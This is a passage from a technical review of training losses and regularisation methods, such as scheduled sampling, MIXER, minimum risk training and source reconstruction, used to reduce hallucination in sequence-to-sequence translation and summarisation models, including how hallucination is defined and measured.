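# Regularisation and modified training losses for reducing hallucination in sequence-to-sequence models

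## How these models are trained, and what counts as hallucination

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes one sequence as input and produces another, such as an English translation of a German sentence or a summary of a news article. The input can also be a table or an image. Neural networks began to do this well around 2014. Their output is usually fluent, but it is not always about the input. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, describe a translation model trained only on medical text. Given the German for "But be subtle about it", it produced a sentence about pharmacokinetic parameters in patients with renal impairment.

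Hallucination is output content that the input, called the source, does not support. Developers can reduce it by cleaning the data, redesigning the network, correcting the output or changing how they train the model. Some training methods change the loss, the number that training minimises. Others regularise the model by adding a constraint, a penalty or noise to keep it from fitting its data too closely or changing too much during training.

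### Tokens, log loss and beam search

The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens covering both of their languages. An encoder turns the source tokens into lists of numbers that represent them in context. A decoder then generates the output one token at a time. At each step, it uses the encoder's numbers and the tokens generated so far to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Most large language models have no separate encoder and instead generate the output as a continuation of the source text.

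Training needs pairs, each with a source and a human-written output, the reference. The standard loss is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the reference, summed over its tokens:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the source, $y_t$ is the reference token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the reference tokens before it. If a reference has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is $-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.1 \approx 3.00$. The less probable token contributes about three quarters of this, and a token's loss grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. No term in the formula depends on whether the source supports the token.

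In training, the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ come from the reference, even where the model would have generated something else, a practice called teacher forcing. In use there is no reference, so the model continues from the tokens it has already generated, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Log loss is closely related to KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each possible output, KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the first distribution's probabilities. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite when the second gives zero probability to something the first allows. With enough data, minimising log loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence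 from the data to the model, so the model has to give some probability to everything that appears in the references. If 30% of the references for some kind of source add a birthplace that the source does not give, the distribution with the lowest log loss also adds a birthplace 30% of the time, so even a perfectly trained model would hallucinate.

A trained model gives only probabilities, so a decoding method is needed to choose the output. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, which can miss a more probable output overall. For example, if the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and their best continuations have probabilities 0.5 and 0.9 respectively, greedy decoding starts with A and ends with an output of probability 0.30, while starting with B would have given 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping the *k* most probable partial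 outputs at each step instead of one, but it still looks for a probable output, which may not be a faithful one. Wang and Sennrich tried beam sizes (*k*) of 1, 4 and 50.

### Contradicting the source and adding to it

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the source document, and much later work on summarisation uses this definition. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document do not count as hallucinations. The paper divides hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the two types with an article stating that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that dates the approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination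 because it contradicts the article. A summary that adds that China has begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one because the article neither supports nor contradicts that claim.

The two papers draw the line between the two kinds slightly differently. Ji and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic only if it contradicts the source, while Maynez and colleagues require only that the model misuse the source's own material. For example, Maynez and colleagues count a summary's description of the politician Zac Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate" as intrinsic because the article does not confirm it.

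Extrinsic content can also be true. The journalist's own summary of the Goldsmith article correctly mentions the year 2016, which the article never gives. Maynez and colleagues think such additions are acceptable if they make a better summary, though they admit that the field has no consensus on this. However, over 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

The meaning of "hallucination" varies by field. Translation researchers mostly use the word for output that is entirely unrelated to the source, like the pharmacokinetics sentence, and treat a wrong date as an ordinary error. Work on large language models uses it more broadly. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) and *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) both count false statements about the world as hallucinations, whether or not the model was given a source. Naming Jeddah as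 the capital of Saudi Arabia is a hallucination in this broad sense, but not in the narrow, source-based sense if the model is accurately summarising an article that makes the same mistake.

### Measuring it

Most papers report BLEU or ROUGE, which were not designed to measure hallucination and compare the output only with a reference, not with the source. BLEU, the usual score for translation, measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference, with a penalty for output that is too short. ROUGE is a similar score for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

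One system's summary of the Goldsmith article scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1 despite getting the party, the first name and the event wrong. The best system that Maynez and colleagues tested averaged 38.4 over 500 articles. The article reports that Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but the summary said that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. It scored well because enough of its words matched the reference, and an invented name lowers the score no more than a missed preposition. The reference also includes "2016", which is not in the source, so a model that writes it gains a match. Across the whole sample, ROUGE scores correlated with human judgements of faithfulness at only 0.16 to 0.20. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives correlations of 0.10 to 0.14 for BLEU, ROUGE and a similar score over two news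 datasets.

Researchers use human ratings to identify hallucinations. Müller and colleagues had an annotator rate each translation for adequacy, meaning whether it conveys the source, and separately for fluency, with the source hidden. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent. But annotators disagree. When Wang and Sennrich applied the same rule with two native German speakers, the two gave the same fluency rating 66% of the time and the same adequacy rating 82% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.44 for fluency and 0.54 for adequacy. Müller and colleagues also included human reference translations without telling the annotator, and 2% of those were rated as hallucinations. A difference of one or two percentage points between systems is therefore hard to interpret.

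The rule also decides the rate. Maynez and colleagues called a summary hallucinated if all three of their annotators had marked at least one of the same words, and on that rule the four systems they rated hallucinated in 73% to 79% of summaries. (A much lower figure for the same study is also in circulation. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) gives it as "over 30%".)

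Human ratings are slow and expensive, so there are many automatic substitutes. The simplest checks whether the named entities in the output (people, places, organisations, often numbers and dates) also occur in the source. *Entity-driven Fact-aware Abstractive Summarization of Biomedical Literature* (2022) reports 62.5% for its own summariser, so more than a third of the entities had no match in the article. But a match is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) gives the example of a summary that correctly mentions three fugitives although the word "three" does not appear in the source. Another system summarised the Goldsmith article with an unfaithful sentence about "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which passes the check because Khan and London both appear in the article.

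Entailment models test more directly whether the source supports the output. They are classifiers that predict whether the source makes the output true, makes it false or leaves it open. Of the measures that Maynez and colleagues compared, entailment correlated best with human judgements of faithfulness, at 0.43, even though their classifier had been trained on pairs of single sentences and not on whole articles. Long sources are difficult because a summary sentence often draws on several places in the text, so *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) proposes checking each summary sentence against the entire document. A worse problem for training is that a model can easily score as perfectly faithful by copying the first sentence of every article. Maynez and colleagues advise using entailment only together with a score like ROUGE.

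Question-answering metrics use one model to write questions and answers from the summary and another to answer the same questions from the source. The score is how often the answers agree. Errors by either model affect the score, and a question can miss the false part of a sentence. For example, from a hallucinated summary about a collapsed coal mine, Maynez and colleagues' system generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed. The source gave the same answer, coal, so this question counted in the summary's favour. Their version's scores hardly correlated with human judgements (0.04). Later versions do much better, and Li and colleagues report that performance depends heavily on the choice of components.

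More recent work often uses a large language model to judge hallucination. In *HalluScan* (2026), the judge splits an answer into separate claims and decides whether the context supports each one. If it supports eight claims out of ten, the hallucination score is 0.2. But these judges have biases. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which tested short hotel descriptions, found that judges marked too many or too few errors, depending on the model. Plain word overlap beat most of the trained measures in that test, apparently because hotel descriptions were unlike the measures' training data.

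### What training might put right

Noisy references are the most obvious possible cause of hallucination. A reference is noisy when it contains something its source does not support. By the criterion Maynez and colleagues used, 76.9% of the journalists' own summaries in their dataset, XSum, were noisy, and the share of model summaries with unsupported content was about the same. Ji and colleagues cite a similar finding for WikiBio, a set of biographies paired with Wikipedia's fact boxes, where 62% of the reference sentences add information that the box lacks. Log loss rewards a model for reproducing this pattern, and one response is to ignore the training examples with the highest loss. Li and colleagues point out that the same models are much more faithful on CNN/DM, another news dataset with cleaner references. Summaries from BART, a widely used pretrained model, were unfaithful 66.7% of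 the time on XSum and 24.7% on CNN/DM. This suggests that noise contributes to hallucination, but the two datasets also call for different kinds of summary, which may explain some of the difference. Noise cannot be the only cause, because Ji and colleagues also cite work in which models hallucinated after training on references with very little of it.

Exposure bias is a second possible cause of hallucination. Under teacher forcing, the preceding tokens are always correct, so a model can learn to rely on them heavily. If it then starts a sentence badly when generating text, it may complete the wrong sentence fluently. Wang and Sennrich proposed this as a partial explanation of hallucination in translation, but noted that other researchers think the problem is overstated. Most remedies involve training the model on its own output.

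Hallucination can also come from weak use of the source. A decoder is also a language model of the output language, and it can greatly reduce its loss just by predicting which words tend to follow which. Müller and colleagues observe that neural translation models, unlike older statistical systems, have no explicit mechanism to make them cover the whole source sentence. If a source is unlike anything in the training data, the decoder may in effect ignore it and produce the kind of text it was trained to write, which in their example was medical English. Exposure bias would explain that example about as well, and a single bad translation is not enough to tell the two apart. One remedy for weak use of the source is to reward the model when the source can be recovered from its output.

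### Two names for the remedies

Ji and colleagues' survey covers this family of methods in one sentence, which mentions "regularization" and "loss reconstruction" without defining either, so readers have to infer the meanings from the works it cites. Loss reconstruction means rewriting the loss, as all the methods cited for it do. Tilted risk minimisation changes how much weight high-loss examples carry in the average. Minimum risk training, Wang and Sennrich's method, minimises the expected error of outputs sampled from the model itself. A set of content-matching constraints penalises a mismatch between a table and the text written from it.

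It differs from source reconstruction, which adds a loss that falls when the source can be recovered from the model's output or internal states. The survey's labels do little to distinguish the two. Müller and colleagues tested source reconstruction, and the survey cites their paper under regularization. It also puts loss truncation there, although that method ignores the examples or tokens with the highest loss and so changes the loss as clearly as any method on the other list.

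## 2015 to 2017: training on the model's own output and recovering the source

Researchers devised the first of these training methods before hallucination was a named target. Around 2015, people building neural translation and captioning systems complained about general quality problems, such as outputs that drifted off course, repeated themselves or left out parts of the source. Some researchers responded by training each model on its own output, to make training more like actual use. Others added a loss for reconstructing the source. Most measured only BLEU or a similar metric, so their results are indirect evidence about unsupported content.

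### How one error spreads

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They were concerned that errors accumulate. Suppose a captioning model receives a photo of a dog on a beach and begins with "a cat". Under teacher forcing, it was trained to continue only correct beginnings, and the cats in its training captions were mostly indoors. The most probable continuation may now be "on a sofa", which adds a second error.

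*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) later used a result from imitation learning, the study of how machines learn from demonstrations, to bound the number of errors a model makes when it generates from its own output. If a model errs at a rate of $q$ per token when the preceding tokens are correct, its expected errors over $T$ tokens lie between $Tq$ and $T^2q$. The lower bound applies if an error does not lead to further errors, and the upper bound if one error can spoil everything after it. For an error rate of 1% and an output of 50 tokens, the bounds are 0.5 and 25 errors.

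The range is so wide that the accumulated error has to be measured. Arora and colleagues had the language model GPT-2 continue passages from Wikipedia and used a fine-tuned GPT-2 as a stand-in for the ideal model. The accumulated error was 61% above the lower bound with greedy decoding and 39% above it when they sampled tokens at random from the model's probabilities. Errors do accumulate, but 1.6 times the lower bound is very far from the worst case for texts of several hundred tokens. These were also free continuations, with no source text to help the model recover from its errors. The paper names hallucination as a likely consequence but measures repetition and vocabulary instead.

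Some researchers doubt that exposure bias is a separate problem. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, objects that nobody had separated it from ordinary failure to generalise. A model that predicts better on new text will also make fewer initial errors, so a better score after a remedy does not show that the remedy worked by reducing exposure bias.

### Scheduled sampling

The simplest remedy came from Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. It changes only the tokens that the decoder receives during training. At each position, the training program tosses a weighted coin. With probability $\epsilon$ the decoder receives the correct preceding token, as in teacher forcing. Otherwise it receives a token that the model has just predicted. The target does not change: whatever the decoder received, it has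 to predict the next token of the reference. The loss is therefore

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, \tilde{y}_{<t})$$

where $\tilde{y}_{<t}$ is the mixture of correct and predicted tokens so far.

The coin has to start heavily weighted towards the correct token, because an untrained model predicts more or less at random. Bengio and colleagues lower $\epsilon$ during training, following a linear, exponential or S-shaped schedule. The S-shaped schedule is $\epsilon_i = k/(k + e^{i/k})$, where $i$ counts the training batches and $k$ controls how fast $\epsilon$ falls. With $k = 1000$, $\epsilon$ begins at 0.999, reaches 0.5 after about 6,900 batches and falls to 0.04 after 10,000.

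On image captioning, scheduled sampling raised BLEU from 28.8 to 30.6, and Bengio and colleagues used it in the system that won the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. Without the gradual schedule, a model that trained on its own tokens from the start scored only 11.2. Choosing at random between the reference and the model's own tokens once per caption, instead of once per token, worked about as badly. A control that used random words in place of the model's predictions still scored 29.2, so perhaps a fifth of the improvement came from noise in general rather than the model's own mistakes.

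Their speech recognition experiment gives clearer evidence of neglect of the source. The model had to label every short frame of a recording. Neighbouring frames often share a label, so under teacher forcing a model can do well by relying on the previous label and barely using the sound. Given correct previous labels, the ordinary model mislabelled 15.0% of frames in the validation data. When it had to rely on its own labels in the test, it mislabelled 46.0%. The best schedule reduced this to 34.5%. Bengio and colleagues argue that the ordinary model had learned to attend too much to the labels and too little to the acoustic input. A translation model that continues its own sentence and ignores the source fails in the same way. However, frame errors are not hallucinations, and none of the captioning scores compared a caption with its image.

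### Huszár's objection

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that scheduled sampling has the wrong optimum. A sound training objective should be lowest when the model's distribution $Q$ equals the data's distribution $P$, so that with enough data and a flexible enough model, training recovers $P$. Statisticians call such an objective consistent. For outputs of two tokens, Huszár's analysis splits the scheduled sampling objective into three terms:

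$$D(P_1, Q_1) + \epsilon \sum_{a} P_1(a)\, D(P_{2 \mid a}, Q_{2 \mid a}) + (1-\epsilon) \sum_{a} Q_1(a)\, D(P_2, Q_{2 \mid a})$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence and $a$ is the first token that the decoder receives. The subscripts 1 and 2 denote the overall distributions of first and second tokens, and $2 \mid a$ denotes the distribution of second tokens that follow $a$. The first two terms are what log loss minimises, except for the weight $\epsilon$. The problem is the last term, which covers the cases where the model's own token $a$ has replaced the real first token. The target is still the second token of the reference, which has no connection with $a$, so the model does best by predicting how often each token comes second overall, regardless of $a$.

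Suppose half the outputs in a dataset are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles". If the model samples "New" when the reference is "Los Angeles", training teaches it to follow "New" with "Angeles". When $\epsilon$, the probability of feeding the model the reference token instead of its own sample, reaches zero, the optimal model writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, it does so a quarter of the time.

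Ranzato and colleagues gave an example of the same problem. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target word is "walk", so the model learns to write "walk" twice.

Having a source reduces this problem. If the sentence to be translated mentions New York, its reference will too, so the wrong pairing never occurs. The objection applies where the source leaves the wording open, as it usually does in captioning. Huszár could only guess why the method had nevertheless won the captioning challenge. He suggested that training had stopped before reaching the optimum, at a model that happened to be good.

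Huszár also predicted that a model trained in this way would learn to ignore its own preceding tokens. Korakakis and Vlachos tested this in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) by measuring how much the source and the tokens already written each influenced the next predicted token, as shares that add up to 1. In models trained with log loss, the source's share dropped as the translation got longer, and after scheduled sampling it dropped less. This shift away from the preceding tokens is in the direction Huszár predicted, but Korakakis and Vlachos think it is an advantage in translation, because the preceding tokens may be wrong while the source stays the same.

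They also found what it costs. When they gave their German-English models the correct preceding tokens, the BLEU score of the log loss model rose from 34.08 to 35.96, as one would expect. The score of the scheduled sampling model fell from 34.65 to 29.84. It had partly forgotten how to continue a correct sentence. Korakakis and Vlachos treated this as a problem for regularisation and added a penalty to the loss:

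$$\lambda \sum_j F_j (\theta_j - \theta_j^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta_j^{*}$ is the value of a weight after ordinary training, $\theta_j$ is its current value, and $F_j$ estimates how much that weight matters for continuing correct text. The penalty discourages changes to important weights while letting the others adapt. BLEU rose to 35.19. On 100 translations, human ratings of adequacy on a five-point scale went from 4.23 with log loss to 4.35 with scheduled sampling and 4.41 with the penalty added. These gains are small and come from a small sample.

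Huszár thought the fault lay with log loss itself, because a model that has to cover everything in the data may also give probability to things that never occur there. He preferred the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the model to the data, which heavily penalises output that is improbable under the data but lets the model drop rarer kinds of output. Nobody can compute this directly, because the data are only a finite set of examples. Huszár suggested approximating it with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell the model's output from real text. *Professor Forcing* (2016) applied adversarial training to exposure bias, though this meant training the second network as well.

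### Scoring whole outputs

Scheduled sampling still judges the model one token at a time. Ranzato and colleagues wanted to train on the score of the complete output, which meant abandoning the fixed target for each position. They used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. The model generates an output $\hat{y}$ by sampling, and a reward $r$ measures how well it matches the reference. The loss is the negative expected reward:

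$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim P}\,[r(\hat{y})]$$

The reward was BLEU for translation and captioning, and ROUGE-2 for headlines. The algorithm compares the reward with a running prediction of what the model would normally get. If the output did better than predicted, training raises the probability of its tokens, and if it did worse, training lowers that probability. The reward does not have to be differentiable, so any score a program can compute will work.

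Training with REINFORCE alone failed because, with about 10,000 possible words at each step, a model that starts from random weights almost never produces anything worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues' solution, MIXER, starts from a model trained with log loss and gradually replaces log loss with REINFORCE, working backwards from the end of the sentence. In translation, with outputs of up to 25 tokens, they trained with log loss alone for 25 passes through the data. For the next five passes, they used log loss for the first 22 tokens and REINFORCE for the last three. They then used log loss for the first 19 and REINFORCE for the last six, and continued in this way until REINFORCE covered the whole sentence.

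The test scores, all with greedy decoding, were:

| Task and score | Log loss | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German-English translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

Some of the improvement comes from the model fitting the particular score it is trained on. A headline model trained on ROUGE-2 got a BLEU of 5.80, compared with 8.16 for the model trained on log loss and 9.32 for one trained on BLEU. If optimising one kind of word overlap can make another kind worse, there is little reason to expect it to improve faithfulness, which neither score measures.

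The paper's sample headlines contain hallucinations, but nobody counted them. For an article about a fourth outbreak of bird flu near Moscow, the model trained with scheduled sampling produced "bird flu outbreak in central china", while MIXER's headline was correct. But MIXER turned a warning that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical measures into a headline stating that Greece "does not take radical measures".

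### Minimum risk training

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, also trained on whole outputs but compared many at once. They took the idea from older statistical translation systems. The risk is the error that the model's output can be expected to have:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{s} \sum_{y} P(y \mid x^{(s)}; \theta)\, \Delta(y, y^{(s)})$$

The first sum runs over the training pairs and the second over possible translations $y$ of the source $x^{(s)}$. $\Delta$ measures each translation's error against the reference $y^{(s)}$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.

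Suppose a source has only three possible translations, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and errors 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The risk is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.46. If training moves the probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the risk falls to 0.14 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.35. Translations with less than the average error gain probability and the others lose it. Log loss depends only on the probability of the reference, so it does not distinguish a nearly right translation from a worse one.

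A real source has far too many possible translations to add up, so Shen and colleagues sample 100 from the model, remove duplicates and add the reference. Larger samples helped little. They then rescale the probabilities within this set $S$:

$$Q(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} P(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how sharply $Q$ favours the more probable candidates. A sentence's probability is a product of many token probabilities, so the probabilities of two reasonable translations can easily differ by a factor of ten billion. With $\alpha = 1$, the more probable one would take practically all the weight and the other would have almost no effect on training. Shen and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.005$, which shrinks that factor to about 1.12. The three translations in the example above would then each get about a third of the weight, and their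 risk would be 0.57. BLEU fell dramatically at $\alpha = 0.1$, and 0.0001 was also worse than 0.005.

When the error was based on BLEU, minimum risk training scored 5.2 to 7.2 points higher than log loss on five Chinese-English test sets. The gains were much smaller for English-French (29.88 to 31.30) and English-German (16.45 to 18.02). Shen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the Chinese-English data had four references per sentence and the others only one. Two evaluators also compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which system had produced each one. One preferred minimum risk training in 54% of cases and log loss in 22%, and the other preferred them in 53% and 25%. In one of the paper's examples, the log loss model translated two US Senate foreign policy assistants in a delegation as "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant", and minimum risk training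 corrected this. But the evaluators judged overall quality, and the paper has no count of unsupported content.

Minimum risk training could still reduce hallucination. A translation unrelated to its source shares hardly any word sequences with the reference, so its error is close to the maximum, and training lowers its probability whenever it is sampled. The method should help less with single invented details or noisy references, because BLEU has the same weaknesses as a training target that it has as a test score. It is therefore better suited to translation, where the main concern is output completely detached from the source, than to summarisation with noisy references. Wang and Sennrich later measured its effect on hallucination in translation.

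These methods may not work for the reasons their inventors gave. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that one of the most common reinforcement learning methods in translation does not optimise the expected reward. They also argue that training is likely to help only where the model was already close to the right translation, and that some gains may come from changes in the shape of the probability distribution that are unrelated to the reward. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) repeats their point that minimum risk training uses biased estimates, but adds that using several samples per source sentence lets the model explore more.

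Models are still trained on their own output. *GRAFT* (2026), a method for planning which software tools a language model should call, groups scheduled sampling and REINFORCE with on-policy distillation, where a student model generates text and a teacher model supplies the targets. On-policy distillation avoids Ranzato and colleagues' "walk walk" problem because the teacher can supply a sensible continuation of whatever the student has written. Mixing reference text with the model's own output is still contentious. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) argues that mixtures in the style of scheduled sampling do not remove exposure bias when a student learns to reason from a teacher's examples.

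### Rebuilding the source sentence

All these methods compare the output with a reference, while source reconstruction brings the source into the loss. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation with Reconstruction*, wanted to stop translation models from skipping some source words and translating others twice. They also noticed that a more thorough search made translations worse. When they raised the beam size from 10 to 1,000, the average translation shrank from 29.9 words to 4.6 and BLEU fell from 35.46 to 1.38. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a thorough enough search finds very short outputs.

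Their model has a third part besides the encoder and decoder, called the reconstructor. As the decoder writes, it produces a list of numbers at each step, its hidden state, from which it predicts the next token. The reconstructor reads all these states and predicts the source sentence from them word by word. The loss has two terms:

$$L = -\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \log R(x \mid s)$$

The first term is ordinary log loss. In the second, $R(x \mid s)$ is the probability that the reconstructor assigns to the source $x$ given the decoder states $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms (Tu and colleagues used 1). They took a fully trained translation model and continued training it with the new loss, at about half the speed. Starting from a trained model seems to matter. In *English-Japanese Neural Machine Translation with Encoder-Decoder-Reconstructor* (2017), the score was 30.76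 when the reconstructor was added to a trained model and 26.04 when the whole system was trained jointly from the start.

The reconstructor can also help during decoding. Beam search produces a set of translations, and the system picks the one with the best combined translation probability and reconstruction score. On Chinese-English tests with a beam size of 10, the ordinary model scored 30.65. Training with reconstruction raised this to 31.17, and using the reconstructor to choose among candidates raised it to 31.73. With a beam size of 100, the full method reached 32.94. Much of the total gain therefore comes from better selection rather than from the changed loss.

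Tu and colleagues used other measures besides BLEU. In 200 sentences, the share of source words left untranslated fell from 18.2% to 16.2%, and the share translated more than once fell from 3.9% to 2.4%. The reconstruction score correlated better with human ratings of adequacy (about 0.5) than of fluency (about 0.3).

Invention is a different error from omission and repetition, and reconstruction discourages invention much less than omission. If the source means "the meeting is at noon" and the translation adds "in Paris", the reconstructor can still rebuild the source perfectly because nothing is missing. The loss rises only when invented content displaces the real content. As with minimum risk training, the benefit should be clearest for translations that are entirely unrelated to the source.

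### Rebuilding records from a table

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, adapted the idea to writing reports of basketball games from tables of statistics. Each game in their dataset, RotoWire, averages 628 records, such as the points scored by one player, and the reports are about 337 words long. A report mentions only a fraction of the records, so trying to reconstruct the whole table would make no sense.

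Instead, Wiseman and colleagues cut the sequence of decoder states into blocks of up to 100 and predict three records from each block. A record consists of an entity, a value and a type, for example a player's name, 27 and points. For a block $b$, the loss is in effect

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \min_{r} \left[-\log p_k(r \mid b)\right]$$

where $p_k$ is the $k$-th prediction and $r$ ranges over the records in the table. The minimum means that each prediction only has to match whichever record it already fits best. In some models they added a penalty on the total variation distance between the three predictions, a measure of how different two distributions are that never exceeds 1.

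To check the reports against the tables, they trained a separate program to extract facts from text and measured what percentage of those facts appeared in the table. The basic model, which could either copy a value from the table or generate a word, scored 47.6% with greedy decoding. Reconstruction raised this to 57.8%, and adding the extra penalty raised it to 60.7%. With a beam size of 5, however, adding the penalty lowered the score from 62.1% to 57.5%, so its value is doubtful. Human-written reports scored 91.8%.

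Human raters also counted facts in sentences from 20 games. They found 2.31 contradictions of the table per sentence for the basic model, 1.83 with reconstruction, and 1.16 with both reconstruction and the penalty. Supported facts per sentence rose from 1.65 to 2.33 and 2.43, respectively. The differences between the basic model and the one with both additions were statistically significant. Among these early papers on training, only this one reports a direct count of statements that conflict with the source. Wiseman and colleagues also use the word "hallucinates", to describe their model writing that a team won "in front of their home crowd". Their extraction program would miss that phrase because it only extracts names paired with values.

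A more effective change than reconstruction was to have the model first decide whether to copy, and to train it directly on which record each copied word came from. This model got 68.9% of its facts right with no reconstruction loss, though Wiseman and colleagues point out that its training is itself a kind of reconstruction at the level of single words. A fixed template filled in with names and numbers got 99.4% right, but its BLEU score was far lower.

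The data also limited what any loss could achieve. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (Wang, 2020) found that the tables support only about 60% of the content in the RotoWire reports. The log loss term therefore trained models to add unsupported facts, while the reconstruction term trained them to stay close to the table. Wang built a cleaner and larger version of the dataset and combined it with a new form of table reconstruction.

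### When rebuilding is too easy

Both of these losses reconstruct the source from hidden states rather than from the output words. A hidden state can hold hundreds of numbers, and the decoder needs only some of them to choose the next word. Training can lower the reconstruction loss by storing a copy of the source in the rest, without changing the output. Müller and colleagues had this problem in their first attempts, when the reconstruction loss quickly fell almost to zero. Niu, Xu and Carpuat (2018) also saw it in *Bi-Directional Differentiable Input Reconstruction for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, where the hidden-state version became extremely good at rebuilding its training sentences but hardly translated any better.

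Niu and colleagues train one model to translate in both directions, with a tag to mark the language. The model translates a sentence and then translates its output back into the source language. The loss is the ordinary log loss plus the negative log probability of recovering the original sentence. The log loss is still needed because the model could otherwise make the source easy to recover by simply copying it.

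It is difficult to pass the training signal back through the words. Training adjusts weights by calculating how a tiny change in each one would affect the loss. But a tiny change almost never alters which word has the highest score, so the calculation returns zero. One way round this is reinforcement learning, which doesn't need that calculation. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it, with a reward for the overlap in characters and words between the source and its back-translation.

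Niu and colleagues used the straight-through Gumbel softmax instead. At each step the decoder gives every word $k$ in the vocabulary a score $a_k$. The method adds random noise $G_k$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and picks the word with the highest total, which amounts to sampling from the model's probabilities. In the backward calculation, it pretends that the decoder had output a smooth mixture of words:

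$$\tilde{e} = \mathrm{softmax}\left((a + G)/\tau\right)$$

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how even they are. If three words have scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.1 and the noise is zero, the decoder outputs the first word. With $\tau = 2$, the value in the paper, the backward calculation uses weights of 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. The gradient can then reflect that a little more weight on the second word would have made the source easier to recover. This gradient is only an approximation, because the decoder never output that mixture.

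The decoder must produce these translations by continuing from its own words. With teacher forcing, the sampled words would not form a coherent sentence, and using it here gave worse results in early trials than no reconstruction at all. The method therefore trains the model on its own output and also trains it to recover the source, and a gain in its scores could come from either.

Niu and colleagues tested translation in both directions between English and four other languages (Swahili, Tagalog, Somali and Turkish), with 60,000 to 207,000 training pairs per language and five training runs for each model. Reconstruction from sampled translations, without added noise, gave small gains in all eight directions, raising BLEU by 0.22 to 0.66 points. Reconstruction from hidden states changed BLEU by −0.19 to +0.21 points. They measured translation quality only with BLEU, but Müller and colleagues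 adopted the sampled version a year later and tested it for hallucination.

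## 2018 to 2021: the first tests of regularisation in translation

Researchers began counting hallucinations in translation in 2018. A group at Google, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, found a simple way to make translation models produce text unrelated to the source. They then tested whether regularisation made the models harder to break. (Later papers usually cite this work as Lee and colleagues.)

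### Breaking a translation with one extra token

The test starts with a sentence that the model already translates tolerably well. A program inserts one token into the source, has the model translate the altered sentence, and compares the two translations. If they have almost no words in common, it counts a hallucination. The scores come from a version of BLEU that uses only single words and pairs of words, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original translation must score above 0.09 against the reference, and the new translation must score below 0.01 against the original one.

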